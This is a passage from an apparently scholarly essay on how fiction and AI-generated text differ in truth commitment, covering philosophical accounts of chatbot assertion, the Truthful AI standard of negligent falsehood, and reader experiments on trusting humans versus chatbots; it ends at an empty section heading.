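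Fiction can still get background facts wrong. Searle says Conan Doyle would have blundered if he had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route. How accurate the background must be depends on the kind of fiction. Kurt Vonnegut's readers accept a trip to an invisible planet in a microsecond, but the same trip would baffle readers of a Holmes story. Authors also seem to invent settings less than they invent characters or events. Dubourg and colleagues had a GPT model score more than 65,000 works for how far they depart from reality, and events generally scored highest, followed by characters and then settings. The scores depend on what the model had learned about each title, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, but they suggest that a novel's streets and stations are more likely to be real than the events that happen there.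 Readers pick up information from such backgrounds, some of it false.

Knowing the kind of fiction does not always tell you which facts to keep. In a discussion of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, considered a proposed rule that a model should by default say nothing untrue. The reader imagined using a model to help with historical fiction, and would want to hear that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the field at that moment. (Trained skirmishers could reload lying down, though slowly and awkwardly.) The reader added that it might be "the other way around" for a writer who cared about the timing of the battle but wanted magically enhanced weapons.

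The duke's position and the workings of a musket are both background facts, and only the writer's plan determines which one the scene must get right. A model drafting the battle scene has to infer that plan or ask about it. It can also put the point about muskets in a note beside the scene. Because the note is outside the fiction, the writer can hold it to the same standard as any other factual answer. People who later read the novel won't know the plan. They will probably assume that its muskets work as real ones did and care less whether the duke really stood where the scene puts him.

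Novelists can make claims about the world more openly through general statements about people. Tolstoy begins *Anna Karenina* with the remark that happy families are alike and unhappy ones differ. Searle counts this as a genuine assertion that is part of the novel but not part of the fictional story. Many general claims in novels, though, express only a character's view. Huckleberry Finn believes he is sinning when he helps Jim escape from slavery, and readers understand that Mark Twain did not agree.

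Lewis described an understanding between some authors and their readers that a story will keep to what the author believes is true on general questions, if not on particular ones. Novelists rarely give evidence for such general claims. Lewis thought that readers often already have it from living in the world, and that a story can make them notice what that evidence supports. He also warned that if their experience is misleading, a story can make a falsehood just as convincing. Readers of generated fiction can check a model's remark about grieving widowers against their experience of widowers, but to check a footpath near Manchester they would have to go there or find a map.

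The fictional frame gives the least protection to statements about named living people. Lewis imagined an insider's scandalous political exposé, with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague", whose readers would take even the particulars as true. Real names make the connection more direct, and Lejeune's remark about the aura of truth around them applies here too. If a novelist has a serving politician accept a bribe in a hotel room, readers may doubt that the meeting took place but still believe that the politician is corrupt. A scene in which the same politician turns into a lizard creates no such belief. Anything discreditable in a novel that a reasonable reader might take to be true of the real person still counts as a claim about that person, who in many countries can sue over it.

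### Mixed forms

Historical novels vary in how much of their background is meant to be accurate. Friend says that the point of Gore Vidal's seven "Narratives of Empire" novels is to introduce readers to American history as Vidal interpreted it. Their two invented families serve mainly to give a view of real events. A reader may reasonably expect the elections and wars in these books to be accurate, but would expect much less accuracy from a pirate romance with a few real ports in it. In either kind of book, a private conversation between two historical figures is probably invented, even if both were in the same place that day.

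In an alternate history, the author openly changes something, such as letting Napoleon win at Waterloo. That would be a mistake in an ordinary historical novel, but here it is the premise. The rest of the background mostly stays in place, so readers would want an explanation if Napoleon had tanks. Friend contrasts this genre with counterfactual history, a kind of non-fiction in which historians consider what might have been. A historian who claims that a French victory would have delayed German unification has to defend the claim with evidence, while a novelist only has to make it believable.

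Satire can exaggerate wildly, but it usually depends on something real. *Candide* is full of impossible adventures, but the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 did happen, and Voltaire used it against the doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds. An invented earthquake would have been a much weaker argument. Similarly, a sketch in which a named minister sells a hospital for a sandwich is not a claim that the sale happened, but it does suggest that the minister has been selling public property too cheaply. If the minister has sold nothing, the sketch has misled its audience.

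Lewis called the philosopher's example "a concise bit of fiction". Readers understand that Maria, the watch collector with the unreliable inventory, is invented. But anyone who offers a thought experiment is still committed to the situation being possible. Lewis wondered whether there could be a dignified beggar, and suggested that a sufficiently detailed story about one could prove it. A story with a hidden contradiction could also persuade readers that something impossible is possible. So even if a model gets no facts wrong in a thought experiment, it can make a serious error by presenting an impossible situation as possible.

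A film "based on a true story" depicts real people and events without indicating which scenes viewers should believe. Dubourg and colleagues argue that the further a story departs from reality, the clearer it becomes to audiences that nobody means to deceive them. If so, dramas that stay close to the facts make this least clear. They mention *The Imitation Game*, about the codebreaker Alan Turing, as a film that draws on real people and events. Turing did work on breaking the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The film also shows him keeping quiet about a Soviet spy on his team, which no historical evidence supports, and both parts look equally authentic on screen.

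## Whether a model's output is an assertion

Suppose a chatbot writes an encyclopedia entry that says an old stone bridge opened in 1794, and then a fairy tale about a troll who lives under it. If the bridge opened in 1812, most people would say the chatbot got the date wrong, but nobody would call the troll an error. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can assert anything, but they have to explain this difference whichever view they take.

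### What a speaker has to lose

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. First, being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and people would use chatbots much less if the answers weren't right fairly often. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending. People who complain that a model "hallucinates" assume this distinction, because they mean falsehoods presented as fact, not the plot of a story they asked for. Third, chatbots behave rather like people who have asserted something, in that they defend a claim, explain it, and often withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported.

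Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also require that an asserter's outputs have descriptive functions, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. A model straight from pre-training fails the first requirement because its outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations of a text. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fails the second.

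As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctions work through credibility. Listeners must keep track of how reliable a speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human feedback may make models sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a bad reputation could harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to complaints, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees.

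The computational linguist David Schlangen makes a similar argument in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025). He argues that someone who repeats a chatbot's claim has to defend it alone, often unexpectedly, because they can't refer challenges back to the chatbot as they could to a friend. He doubts that retraining or citing sources would solve this. Retraining a model that gives bad answers makes it accountable only in aggregate, and a model that attributes every claim to a source may also get the attribution wrong. The second objection seems too pessimistic when readers can check the source.

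On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the bridge entry still differs from the fairy tale, because a text can have a descriptive function even if nobody has asserted it. The entry's function is to describe the bridge, and it does this badly if the date is wrong. But the same fine-tuned model writes both texts, so whether an output has a descriptive function must depend on the kind of text it is.

### Asserting by degrees

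Williams and Bayne think this mixed result points to something between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is doing something like what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. But she may only half understand her words, and a reputation for inaccuracy wouldn't seriously harm her. They call such a speaker a proto-asserter, meaning one who has only some of an asserter's features or has them only partly. They argue that chatbots are also proto-asserters, but with a different mix of features.

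Part of their evidence is that models seem to have some of what critics say they lack. A blind person can partly understand "red", so a system trained only on text might too. In two of Meta's LLaMA models, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting that activity, they could make the models treat false statements as true, which suggests something a little like belief. Models did worse on tests of reasoning about other people's states of mind, although those tests were run several generations of models ago. The self-cleaning thermometer doesn't qualify as a proto-asserter, since it can't defend a reading or switch from stating to joking.

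Green and Michel had objected to the idea of partial speech acts, arguing that one either asserts something or doesn't, as with promising or betting. Williams and Bayne reply that children acquire the underlying abilities piecemeal, so a sharp threshold is hard to believe in. They are probably right about the abilities. But a reader of the bridge entry wants to know whether anyone will answer for the date. Learning that it was "partly" asserted doesn't help much, because the reader would still have to check it.

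On this view, the entry is easy to distinguish from the fairy tale, because one reason for counting chatbots as proto-asserters is that they appear to switch between such modes.

### Giving one's word

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on largely moral grounds that present models cannot assert. When people tell each other things in the ordinary way, they give their word, and this depends on cooperation. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a joint activity in which each side contributes what the shared purpose requires. Almotahari adds that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the listener, a disposition to give the listener's conversational goal its proper weight and act accordingly.

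People in a joint activity ought to return each other's discursive respect, and anyone who benefits from it without returning it is "mooching". So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect too. Almotahari thinks users owe them no such respect. It follows that chatbots don't have discursive respect, can't cooperate in Grice's sense and can't assert.

Defenders of chatbot assertion can reply that something close to assertion is good enough. Freiman and Miller point out that an airport announcement has the same function, and gives passengers the same knowledge, whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if this "quasi-assertion" depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way than people do when they give their word.

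The weakest premise is that people owe chatbots no respect in return. Someone who suspects that they do could reason from that to the conclusion that chatbots may be cooperative. The argument's own conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for speech that transmits knowledge in this direct, cooperative way and allows that others may use the word more widely.

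Almotahari suggests that people might still learn from a model, as they learn the time from a reliable clock. The wrong date in the bridge entry would then be a faulty reading rather than a false assurance. But a clock face shows only the time, while a chatbot produces opening dates and stories about trolls in the same window, so its users need some way to tell which outputs are readings.

### Speaking for someone else

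A model's output may be an assertion even if the model isn't the one asserting. In *proxy assertion*, someone or something makes a claim on behalf of a person or organisation, known as the principal. Nickel, who proposed this account of machine speech in 2013, compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks, but her father is responsible for the request. Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that models assert on their own account, accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions.

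The account works best when an organisation takes responsibility for whatever its system produces, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. A county that puts the bridge entry on its website has claimed that the bridge opened in 1794, but it claims nothing about trolls when it puts the fairy tale on its children's page, because it publishes the entry as fact and the tale as fiction.

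In an ordinary chat, it is much less clear who the principal is. The user asked about the bridge because they didn't know the answer, and nobody at the company that built the chatbot has seen the reply. Williams and Bayne relay a second objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A spokesman who reads out a script only passes on someone else's claim, but one who is free to improvise makes his own claims about what his principal thinks, and needs the abilities of any other asserter. A chatbot that composes its own sentences looks more like the improviser, so calling it a proxy still leaves the question of whether it can assert.

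This second objection matters less to a reader who only wants to know whom to hold responsible. A company that lets a machine produce unscripted text in its name can be responsible for the results, whatever the machine's abilities. The missing principal is a more serious problem, and Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy account can't solve it.

Philosophers had already worried about who is responsible when a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon does harm. Löhr thinks speech creates a different responsibility gap, because an assertion, promise or order always produces commitments and entitlements between particular parties. Suppose a chatbot tells a lorry driver that a bridge can carry 20 tonnes. Even if the bridge holds, the driver seems entitled to ask whoever made the claim for reasons. For Löhr, the best candidate for the speaker appears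 to be the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

The gap matters most for texts with a strong truth commitment and hardly matters for the fairy tale, because no reader would ask anyone for evidence that the troll exists.

### Output as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the premise that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless. The main theories of meaning require speakers to have communicative intentions, to follow conventions they could have broken, or to have the right causal connection to what they talk about. Mallory accepts that the chatbots of the time met none of these requirements. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

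The proposed solution treats chatbots as props, in Walton's sense, in a game where users pretend the chatbot is a character who can talk. Such a game can teach people about the real world. For example, someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by being told it is on the arch of the Italian boot, without believing Italy is a boot.

This view makes users look less foolish. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that she could rationally have imagined an intelligent listener while believing there was none.

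Ruyant reaches a similar view from the way models process text. They split it into tokens, which are often only pieces of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". These pieces don't name parts of what the word describes, so Ruyant infers that tokens represent language and not the world. This is a weak argument, because the letters in a printed encyclopedia don't name parts of things either, yet the encyclopedia describes the world. A better argument is that developers train these models on texts and not on direct data about what the texts describe. Ruyant concludes that reading the output as a description of the world is misuse, like using a map of Lisbon to find one's way around Brussels.

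Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism underrates chatbots, which they think really are closer than calculators to being speakers. Mallory sees no deep difference between the two, except that a chatbot is a better prop for conversation. A more important problem for the bridge case is that if all output is pretence, the entry and the fairy tale are both pretence, so fictionalism doesn't distinguish them.

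Mallory can account for the difference between informing and storytelling within the make-believe. Users imagine a well-informed character telling them when the bridge opened, or a character telling them a story. Afterwards they believe the date but not that the troll exists. Both statements belong equally to the make-believe, so users have to rely on the genre and on what they know about the system's accuracy to decide which to believe.

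For Ruyant, the difference arises when someone adopts the text. An engineer's planned bridge is a fiction until somebody builds it, and a generated news article likewise becomes a real one when a person publishes it and is responsible for it. This explains the county's website well, but not the private user who reads the date, believes it and tells nobody. Ruyant would call that misuse, and he thinks people who treat chatbots as agents mostly do so playfully or instrumentally. Yet he also holds that what a model represents depends on norms of use, which makers, institutions or settled practice can establish. If people get used to looking up dates with chatbots and developers encourage them, this "misuse" could become the norm. He could reply that norms must also fit what a tool is good for, but a chatbot that can search an archive is fairly good for looking up dates.

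Reynolds (August 2026) accepts that the output is part of a make-believe but denies that this settles how to assess it. "The bridge opened in 1794" can be correct within the make-believe, false about the world and effective on a tourist leaflet. Once the county prints the sentence, an archivist may check it and the county can withdraw it, even though the words are the same. Reynolds presents this as extending the fictionalist analysis, not refuting it, so a fictionalist can agree that the date needs checking.

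Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that conversations with chatbots are not merely simulated. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a computer that multiplies really calculates, and a chess program really makes moves. Denis thinks conversation is more like chess than like a storm. Suppose a chatbot objects to a researcher's hypothesis, she challenges the objection, and the chatbot reformulates it. Each has responded to the other and changed the course of the exchange. A book might also provoke her, but its text won't change when she argues with it.

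Human speakers, however, also take on commitments that they may have to justify. Denis grants this and distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In interactional reciprocity, each contribution affects the next, and chatbots take part in that. Normative reciprocity requires participants who are responsible for what they say, and a real exchange doesn't show that chatbots are. Nor does it give their output any authority, since a real conversation can contain a fairy tale as easily as an encyclopedia entry. Leighton (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that disputes about whether models speak conflate distinct dimensions of meaning and agency. For example, the bridge entry could be meaningful and part of a real conversation even if nobody is responsible for the date it gives.

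### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar wants people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether it is true or false, like a student trying to sound as if they had done the reading. Some philosophers argue that chatbots produce bullshit in this sense, even when their output is true, because chatbots are built to produce convincing text and can't care about anything. The weaker version of this claim is only that chatbots are indifferent to truth. A stronger version adds that they mislead people about what they are doing, which is harder to establish because it requires something like an intention.

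The charge fits a model that has only been pre-trained better than one that developers have also fine-tuned for correctness. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the fine-tuned model's outputs may have the function of being true. A defender of the charge can answer that rewarding a system for correct answers doesn't make it care whether its answers are correct. Even if that is so, it is unclear why caring should matter so much to someone who wants an accurate date.

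Reynolds prefers to ask whether the facts can affect the output. This question is more useful in practice because "It doesn't care" is equally true of a chatbot that can search the county archive and one that can't, but only the first is likely to correct a wrong date.

The bullshit charge also depends on the difference between genres. A storyteller can be indifferent to whether trolls exist without anyone calling the story bullshit, but indifference to the truth is a fault in the bridge entry because readers expect encyclopedia entries to be true.

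### A standard for statements

One can set a standard for generated text without settling what a model is. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) applies its standard to a system's statements, not its beliefs. In its terms, an honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful system states only what is true. An examiner can test the bridge entry for truthfulness just by finding out when the bridge opened, but testing it for honesty would require knowing what it means for a model to believe something. An honesty rule could also backfire, because a system that gained by stating a falsehood could satisfy the rule by coming to believe it.

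Since no system can be right every time, Evans and colleagues propose banning *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. The date 1794 would be negligent if a good current system could easily have found 1812 in the archive, but perhaps not if every surviving record said 1794. The standard could become stricter as systems improve, and nobody would have to prove intent to deceive or trace any harm. Special bodies could rule on disputed statements, although Evans and colleagues worry that political interests might capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

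*Narrow truthfulness* requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods, while a broader kind would also require it not to mislead. Suppose a system's entry on a bridge correctly says that it opened in 1812 and can carry 20 tonnes, but omits that engineers closed it last month. The entry is narrowly truthful, but it could still mislead a lorry driver into trying to cross. *Truthfulness amplification* uses the narrow kind to get some of the benefits of the broad kind. If the driver asks whether the entry was misleading, a narrowly truthful system can't falsely answer that it wasn't. It could decline to answer, but its refusal would also warn the driver.

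Checking whether a model's statements are true requires a rule for what counts as a statement. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. As an answer to a factual question, this is false. In an encyclopedia entry on folklore, the same words could correctly report what some people believe, and in a fairy tale they could explain how a troll lost his bridge. An examiner who compared every sentence with the world would reject the fairy tale because trolls don't exist. But exempting everything inside a story would also exempt a false accusation against a real person, such as a county engineer.

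One possible rule is that content counts as a statement if it falls within the genre's scope of commitment. The date in the entry would count and the troll would not, but the accusation against the engineer would count even though it appears in the fairy tale. Anyone applying the rule would first have to identify the genre, and might get it wrong.

Truthfulness amplification depends on the same rule. If a user finishes the fairy tale and asks "Was any of that misleading?", the model might reply in the troll's voice that every word was true. That reply would be part of the story, so an examiner could not fairly call it a falsehood. The question is useful only if the model answers from outside the story and the user can tell that it has.

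## What experiments show about readers

Excusing an invented troll in a fairy tale but not a wrong date in an encyclopedia entry is fair only if readers treat the two differently. Psychologists have tested this mostly by giving people the same words under different labels. Experimental philosophers have asked people to judge speakers whose claims turn out to be false, and a few researchers have used a machine as the speaker. People wrote most of the texts in these experiments, so applying the results to generated text requires some caution.

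### One text under two labels

In 1994 the psychologist Rolf Zwaan told some readers that a text came from a newspaper and others that it came from a novel. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results. Readers who thought the text was news read it faster and better remembered what had happened and in what order, while those who thought it came from a novel better remembered the exact wording. This would be expected if people read news mainly for the facts and pay more attention to the prose when they read novels.

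In 2014 Altmann and colleagues looked for a similar difference in brain activity. When readers believed a text was factual, the activity involved motor areas, which the researchers took as a sign that readers were reconstructing what people in the text had done. When readers believed it was fiction, the activity involved networks used for thinking about other people and imagining possible events. But most brain areas take part in many tasks, so these patterns are only weak evidence of what a reader is doing.

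Hartung and colleagues suspected that readers inferred more from these labels than whether a text was true. Newspapers and novels differ in style, and people read them in different situations and for different purposes. Someone following directions to a station attends to the order of the turns, while the same person reading about a landscape in a novel is more likely to think of places they have known. The older experiments could not separate the effect of believing a text from that of expecting a certain kind of text.

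Hartung and colleagues left out the newspaper and introduced stories either as based on true events or as fictional. Each participant in their online experiment read one of four short Dutch stories by a creative-writing student, rated how absorbed they had been and how much they liked it, and tried to recognise pictures of events from it. Hartung and colleagues expected people to read the "true" stories faster and remember them better, as Zwaan's readers had. With 1,742 people in the final sample, they found no evidence that the label made any difference. Telling the story in the first or third person did affect some of the answers, so the measures could detect at least some differences.

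Hartung and colleagues concluded that the reading situation matters more than the bare belief that a story is true, because people read a newspaper or a novel with a familiar goal. This fits Miller's view that a genre is defined by what people use it to do. But the experiment had no newspaper condition, so the conclusion depends on a comparison with older studies that used other texts. "Based on true events" is also a weak assurance of truth because readers can't tell which scenes it covers, as with films that carry the same phrase. The stories also read like literature under either label. In one of them, a narrator describes a photograph of a grandmother and a small girl with cheeks "glowing like match heads". Readers who reach that sentence may start reading the text as a story, whatever they read in the introduction.

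The experiment measured absorption, liking and memory rather than belief, which is a bigger limitation for judging truth commitment. A reader can be equally moved by stories about a real grandmother and an invented one and still believe that only the first existed. The result therefore doesn't show that readers ignore a fictional frame when they decide what to believe.

Kakimova and Salgaro (2024), in *What if Hitler had won WWII and met Kennedy in 1964?*, came closer to measuring belief. They used paragraphs from *Fatherland*, Robert Harris's novel about a world where Nazi Germany won the war. About half of their 74 participants read the original, in which Hitler is still alive in 1964. The rest read a version that moved the events to 1941, when they did not contradict history. Readers of the original rated it as less factual and more surprising. Their eye movements also suggested extra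 effort at the first phrase that conflicted with the historical record.

These readers were evidently checking a novel against what they knew of the real world, even though both versions were fiction. But almost everyone knows that Hitler did not live until 1964. Few readers could check the year a small town's bridge collapsed, and a wrong year would probably not surprise them or take them extra effort to read.

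### What readers take away from fiction

Readers are most likely to pick up facts from a story when they can't check them. In experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues, people read fictional short stories that contained some false statements about the world, and later repeated some of them as answers in a general-knowledge quiz. The false statements were background details, which readers of realistic fiction expect an author to get right. A generated detective story that gives a wrong boiling point could presumably mislead readers in the same way.

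When asked, readers do not seem to expect much fact from fiction. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* (Wimmer, Richter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Appel and Malečkar as evidence that people don't usually think of fiction as presenting real objects, persons or events. If so, people can expect little fact from fiction in general and still absorb particular errors from it. One explanation is that people remember a fact more easily than its source.

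Some readers look for truth in novels, though of a more general kind. For *Is there truth in fiction?* (2024), Lugea, Fernandez-Quintanilla and colleagues ran weekly reading groups on novels whose main characters have dementia. The 31 participants were social work students, members of the public, carers and people with dementia. In one extract, a woman dressing for a wedding can picture her mother's earrings but can only think of them as "the things that hang from ears". A carer may well ask whether dementia is like that, though nobody would ask whether this woman exists. Lugea and colleagues report that participants did search the extracts for some kind of truth.

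The groups were small, and the questionnaire for people with dementia prompted them to compare the extracts with their own lives. Still, the result supports the idea that a novel's scope of commitment can include what an experience is like. The novelists had different backing for what they wrote about that experience. One was a neuroscientist, several had a parent or grandparent with dementia, and others had only done research for the book. A model asked for a similar scene can draw on all of these novels, but it has no relative with dementia whose experience it could compare with the scene.

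Fiction might also influence people who are hostile to its message, because they might be readier to pick up a text if it is only a story. Wimmer and colleagues tested this by studying the congeniality bias, the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already believes. They asked people about their attitude to refugees, then let them choose between three texts that portrayed migrants favourably: a fictional short story, a piece of journalistic reportage and an expository text, which explains a subject without telling a story.

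The bias had no consistent connection with whether the narrative was fiction or reportage in either the first experiment (548 participants) or the second (1,023). Whether the text told a story at all mattered a little more. When Wimmer and colleagues pooled the two experiments, people with negative attitudes to refugees tended to prefer the expository text to both kinds of narrative, although the second experiment alone did not show this effect. In a third experiment, with 220 participants, people who chose an expository text mostly wanted comprehensive information, while those who chose a true story mostly wanted an emotional experience.

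A "fiction" label did not make people more willing to read an unwelcome message. However, the experiments measured what people chose to read, and readers might still have believed the reportage more than the short story. Kakimova and Salgaro measured attitudes before and after reading. Agreement with fascism fell in both of their groups, whether the passage contradicted history or not. But both groups read about the Nazi regime, and no comparison group read about something else. Answering the same questions twice could account for some of the change.

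### Whether a claim has to be true

Readers who take a statement as a claim about the world may still disagree about what standard its author had to meet. On one view, people should assert only what is true or, more strictly, only what they know. On another, they need good reasons for believing a claim, and have done nothing wrong if it turns out to be false. The difference matters for generated text because a model can repeat a reputable source's mistake, or give a correct date without any source.

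*The test of truth* (Turri, 2013) gives some everyday evidence for the stricter view. People answer "Do you know what time it is?" exactly as they answer "What time is it?", and someone asked for a fact can decline by saying "Sorry, I don't know". It also sounds contradictory to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is". In Turri's experiments about Maria, the watch collector, most people rejected her claim when it was false, but nearly everyone approved of the same claim when the inventory was right.

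Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, got a very different result. In the scenario, June reads the time from a station clock and tells a friend on the phone that it is 5.30, but the clock stopped weeks ago and it is really 4.18. Only 1% of participants thought her statement was true, but 85% thought it permissible or appropriate for her to make it. When Kneer asked other participants whether June *should* say it, as Turri had asked about Maria, 65% said she should.

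The result holds in at least three countries. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) reports two experiments with 1,091 participants in total. In one, Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has recently switched to a German one. Between 75% and 83% of participants in each country said that Bob should say she drives an American car.

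In the other experiment, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. When he had found the flight on the departures list, at least 96% of participants in every country accepted his answer. When he only had a hunch, 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese accepted it. People seem to object to claims made without grounds.

Turri disputed this in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2020), which used Maria's story again to test the critics' suggestion that people had judged her less favorably because the story mentioned that her inventory was imperfect. Deleting that sentence made no difference to the 210 participants' answers. About 93% said she should claim to own the watch when she did own it, and about 19% said so when she did not.

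A second experiment, with 399 participants, tested justification itself. Turri asked whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. When she had it, 98% said yes, compared with 40% when she did not. When participants could choose between "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", 83% and 10% chose "actually does". Perhaps ordinary people don't consider a reason good once they know that it led to a falsehood. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But most of Kneer's participants thought that Bob was justified despite Jill's German car, and offering an answer such as "only seems to" encourages people to judge with hindsight.

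The disagreement may come partly from the word "should". In their review of the research, Kneer and Marsili describe an experiment in which Marsili and Wiegmann repeated Turri's original question and then asked people what they had meant. Most had been thinking about what would help Maria achieve her aims. She presumably wants to give her guest correct information, so saying something false would not help. When Marsili and Wiegmann changed the scenario so that people thought about rules instead, people mostly accepted the false claim.

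This can't be the whole explanation, because Kneer also asked what Bob *should* say and at least three quarters still accepted the false claim. The scenarios differ in other ways that might matter. For example, Maria's watch ought to be somewhere in her house, and people may feel she could have gone to look.

Defenders of a truth rule also suggest that a speaker like June breaks the rule but has an excuse, like a driver who promises to meet someone at the airport but whose car breaks down on the way. People would then call her statement permissible because they don't blame her for it. Kneer and Marsili think the experiments count against this. Marsili and Wiegmann let participants answer that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently, but almost nobody did. Most said that she had broken no rule.

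Kneer and Marsili ran several of the experiments they review, so they are not neutral judges. But Pozzi and Mazzarella found similar results while working on a different problem, how confident speakers' reputations change. Speakers lost some credibility when they happened to be right without good reasons, but not when they were wrong for good reasons. Losing credibility is close to the ordinary meaning of being answerable for a claim, and measuring it avoids asking anyone what a speaker "should" say.

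Kneer and Marsili propose that truth decides whether an assertion succeeds, while grounds decide whether the speaker was entitled to make it. June was entitled to say it was 5.30, but her friend still ended up with the wrong time. On balance the evidence supports this division, though Turri's results show that people don't always distinguish the two. The evidence also gives some support to the ban on negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues proposed, which also allows well-founded mistakes.

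### When the speaker is a machine

That tolerance may not extend to chatbots. The University of Graz has described a preliminary study, with more than 3,000 participants, in which Kneer's team adapted the airport scenario. A traveller asks at a counter which gate the flight to Paris leaves from and is told gate 42. In some versions the person at the counter is guessing, and the guess is either wrong or right by luck. In another, the person knows the gate. In another, the person says gate 42 because the flight normally leaves from there, but today it doesn't.

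Most participants disliked guesses, even correct ones, but counted an answer that was well-founded but wrong as successful communication. When a chatbot gave the answers, they counted only correct and truthful information as successful. "People place very high demands on machines," Kneer said.

The two results together are a little surprising, because if truth decides whether an assertion succeeds, an exchange that sends the traveller to the wrong gate is unsuccessful whether it is with a human or a machine. Participants seem to have given the person at the counter credit for trying, but to have judged the chatbot only by its result. People treat instruments in roughly this way, which recalls Almotahari's suggestion that people might learn from a model as they do from a clock.

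But participants may have applied the same standard to both and expected the chatbot to have better information. A busy employee could reasonably rely on "It normally leaves from gate 42", but this is a poor basis for an answer from an airport's chatbot, because most people would assume it has access to the departures system. The experiments from Haifa found that the evidence listeners expect depends on the context, and the kind of speaker may be part of that context. A useful follow-up would be to tell participants exactly what information the chatbot had and compare it with an employee who had the same information.

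The size of the gap between humans and chatbots is also still unknown. The study belongs to a project called NIHAI. The *NIHAI* page of HERA, a European network that funds humanities research, lists the papers comparing people with chatbots as still in preparation. Until they appear, the result is little more than a reason to suspect that readers judge machines more strictly.

People also judge machines for dishonesty. In *Can a robot lie?* (2021), Kneer asked 399 participants whether an artificial agent could intend to deceive, and they were generally willing to say that it could. According to the University of Graz, people lose all trust in a chatbot if they think it is deliberately giving false information. People who feel deceived by a chatbot will probably judge it dishonest whether or not philosophers think it has anything to lose by lying.

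In another experiment from the same project, Kürthy and Kneer asked people what counts as fake news. According to HERA's summary of their preprint, people were more likely to call a story fake if it was false, and also if it deceived them about its source. Deception about the source could matter even when the story was true. An accurate accident report that imitates a local newspaper might therefore strike readers as fake once they learn that no such newspaper exists to back it.

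All these participants knew who or what was speaking, and researchers told them whether the claim was true, whereas ordinary readers often know neither. Four experiments in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025), a dissertation at the University of Tübingen, come closer to the situation of ordinary readers. Participants read an article about the spread of wolves in Germany, learned that either an AI or a human journalist had written it from the same sources, and then rated its credibility.

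The supposed author made little difference to how credible readers found the articles. In the first three experiments, which used articles written by a person, ratings favoured the journalist slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fourth used an article generated by GPT-3 and found a small but statistically significant advantage for the journalist. Emotional and judgemental language had a larger effect, lowering credibility whoever the supposed author was, even when the article shared most participants' favourable view of wolves.

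Henestrosa also cites an earlier experiment by Tandoc and colleagues, who found that AI-written texts lost credibility when the style was subjective. Henestrosa's participants also penalised the journalist for such language. They may have been responding more to genre than to the author, since readers expect a science article to sound neutral but would hardly mind emotional language in a letter home. But the experiments all took place before ChatGPT's release, and readers have had much more practice with generated text since.

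The Graz and Tübingen results can both be correct. A traveller who has missed a flight knows that gate 42 was wrong and can judge the chatbot that named it strictly. Someone reading a fluent, sourced article about wolves sees no error to react to. In Henestrosa's third experiment, people associated accuracy and objectivity more with an AI than with a journalist, and reading a supposedly AI-written article strengthened this association. Holding machines to high standards may lead readers to trust a machine until they notice a mistake.

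Direct questions produce different answers again. Henestrosa surveyed representative samples of Germans in 2022 and 2023. They preferred a human author on a range of 18 news topics, although about a third had no preference. They were also unsure how automatic writing worked, and around a third kept choosing "perhaps" when offered possible answers to questions such as who is responsible for the content. A text may therefore lead readers to expect that someone is answerable for it, even when they have very little idea who that would be.

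### The same text in many genres

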